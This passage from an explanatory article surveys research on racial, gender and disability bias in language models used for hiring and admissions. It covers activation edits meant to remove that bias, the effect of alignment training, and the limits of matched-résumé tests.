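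Nguyen and Tan then trained a program to find a "race subspace" in Gemma's activations. The program looked for a set of directions such that copying this part of one applicant's activation into another's would change the decision the same way as swapping their names. The best results came from a subspace with 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. Replacing its contents with the average over all races reduced bias by 57 percent in admissions and 38 percent in hiring. Deleting its contents made Gemma reject every job applicant, but so did deleting 500 random dimensions.

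The subspace found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when the researchers presented the admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of sentences, the same edit cut the acceptance rate from 41 to 4 percent. Results for Llama 3.2 3B were weaker still. Bias fell by 32 percent in admissions, and the edit did not work in hiring.

Karvonen and Marks knew of this failure, which is one reason they took their directions from invented scenarios and tested them on real résumés. Their edit changes one direction per attribute at every token and layer, while Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions at one token in one layer. Karvonen and Marks also used models about ten times larger. With so many differences, it is impossible to tell which one made the edit transfer.

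### The effect of alignment training

In experiments with human employers, Black applicants get fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones. The preference that Karvonen and Marks found is therefore unlikely to be a simple copy of human behaviour. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) looked for its source in the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant.

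The study tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Each model chose between two applicants 70,800 times. The applicants differed in qualifications, and each résumé stated the person's gender and race and whether they reported a disability. A regression separated the effects of these labels from those of education, experience and skills. Among the 20 instruction-tuned models, being female raised the odds of selection by 13 percent and being Black by 8 percent, while being disabled lowered them by 6 percent. When a man and a woman are equally qualified, 13 percent higher odds mean that the model picks the woman about 53 times in 100. By comparison, human employers gave women 4 percent more positive responses, Black applicants 32 percent fewer and disabled applicants 41 percent fewer.

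Ten of the instruction-tuned models had a matching base model, which made a direct comparison possible. The table gives each label's effect on the log odds of selection. In brackets is the number of years of education that would have the same effect in the same models, calculated from the regression:

| Label | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 (1.2 years) | +0.126 (1.3 years) |
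| Black | +0.019 (0.9 years) | +0.096 (1.0 years) |
| Disabled | −0.035 (−1.6 years) | −0.087 (−0.9 years) |

Wang and colleagues report that alignment training increased the advantages for female and Black applicants by about 400 percent and the disability penalty by 152 percent. These increases are real and would affect applicants, but much of the growth seems to come from models learning to do the task at all. The base models hardly responded to anything in the résumés, and training also increased the weight of every qualification by 235 to 352 percent. Relative to the weight of a year of education, the advantages for women and Black applicants barely grew, and the disability penalty shrank.

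Wang and colleagues also looked for the change in the activations of Olmo 3 32B. They changed one label of the first applicant in a pair, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and recorded how the last token's activation changed at each layer. They projected this change onto the difference between the unembedding vectors for the answers "1" and "2", which measures how far the label pushes the model towards the first applicant. They then subtracted the base model's result from the instruction-tuned model's. The resulting differences were close to zero in early layers and diverged in later ones. At the last layer they were +0.27 for gender, +0.44 for race and −0.08 for disability.

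This method shows where the difference becomes visible but explains little about its cause. Like the logit lens, it is less reliable in early layers. At the last layer, the projection is nearly the same as the model's preference between the two answers, so the values there largely repeat the behavioural result.

The training data may be a cause. In the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, disability came up slightly less often than gender or race, and examples arguing for the equal standing of disabled people were 34 percent rarer than similar examples about gender and 40 percent rarer than those about race. Testing this explanation would require training a model on more balanced data.

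Other studies suggest that the pattern depends on the models and the test. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten other pairs of base and trained models, using names instead of stated labels. The shifts towards Black and female applicants were only 1.1 to 1.5 points and came largely from a few models. A shift against older applicants was more consistent, averaging 3.6 points and appearing in eight of the ten pairs.

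*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White applicants by 2.1 points. The later models either favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no significant racial gap, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap for race or gender. This may be real progress, but the prompts gave little more than the firm, the job title and the applicant's profile. Models that looked fair in a similarly simple test showed bias when Karvonen and Marks added details.

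### What equal interview rates leave open

If matched résumés get equal interview rates, changing the group that a name suggests makes no difference on average for those résumés and prompts, but individual decisions can still depend on the name. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two applicants in 15 percent of the pairs, but most of these differences cancelled out, so the overall gap in interview rates was only 3 percentage points. Some of the differences probably come from the particular names rather than race, but the rejected applicant still loses an interview because of a name.

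Equal hiring rates also don't show that a model represents the groups in the same way. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used a version of the same hiring task on three smaller open-weight models and found no significant differences in hiring rates. But the projections of the activations onto a direction for expertise differed by race and gender. Steering along that direction changed how many people the models would hire, and in Gemma 2 2B it raised the hiring rate from 50 to 75 percent. A different prompt might cause these hidden differences to affect decisions, though the study did not show this.

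Fuentes and Mueller did not test a debiasing edit. No one seems to have published an independent replication of Karvonen and Marks's edit by December 2026, and it is unclear whether any employer uses the edit.

An interview is also only one step in hiring. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in matched male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. Part of the gap came from adjectives, such as "technical" in the male versions and "understanding" in the female ones. The name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap where their effect was measurable. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that most of the older models they tested were more willing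 to hire women but offered them lower pay. An edit for gender might narrow the pay gap too, because it changes the activations whatever the model is asked, but Karvonen and Marks measured only interviews.

Finally, a matched test can't detect disadvantages already reflected in the résumé. If one group has had less access to good universities or internships, a model that ignores names will still pass on that disadvantage.

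### Who chooses what to edit

An employer or software supplier can choose which attributes to neutralise in an open-weight model, but only the developer can edit the activations of a closed one. The choice also depends on which labelled examples are available. Karvonen and Marks used the categories Black and White, and male and female, partly because existing datasets used them, and they note that they did not study age, disability or other groups.

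Two racial categories won't cover every labour market. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on anonymised résumés from Singapore that still mentioned languages, hobbies and volunteer work. The models could infer ethnicity and gender from these details, and they favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Even in the United States, disputes extend beyond race and gender to age. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims against Workday, a maker of screening software, to proceed. The plaintiffs allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

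Editing out race and gender could leave some applicants worse off. Such an edit moves activations only along the race and gender directions, so if a disability label changes the activations at right angles to both, its effect remains. In the results of Wang and colleagues, the effects of the three labels add up. A disabled Black woman therefore has a combined log odds of 0.119 + 0.079 − 0.066 = 0.132 against an equally qualified White man without a disability, and the average instruction-tuned model would choose her about 53 times in 100. If an edit removed only the effects of race and gender, the disability effect of −0.066 would remain, and the model would choose her about 48 times in 100. Nobody has tested whether real edits behave this way.

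Adding disability to the list of edited attributes may not be enough either. "Disabled" covers conditions with little in common, so a single direction may represent them poorly. The aim of the edit is also less clear than for race or gender. As Wang and colleagues point out, US disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation as well as identical treatment, and a model whose activations no longer distinguish disabled applicants from others may overlook a request for an accessible interview.
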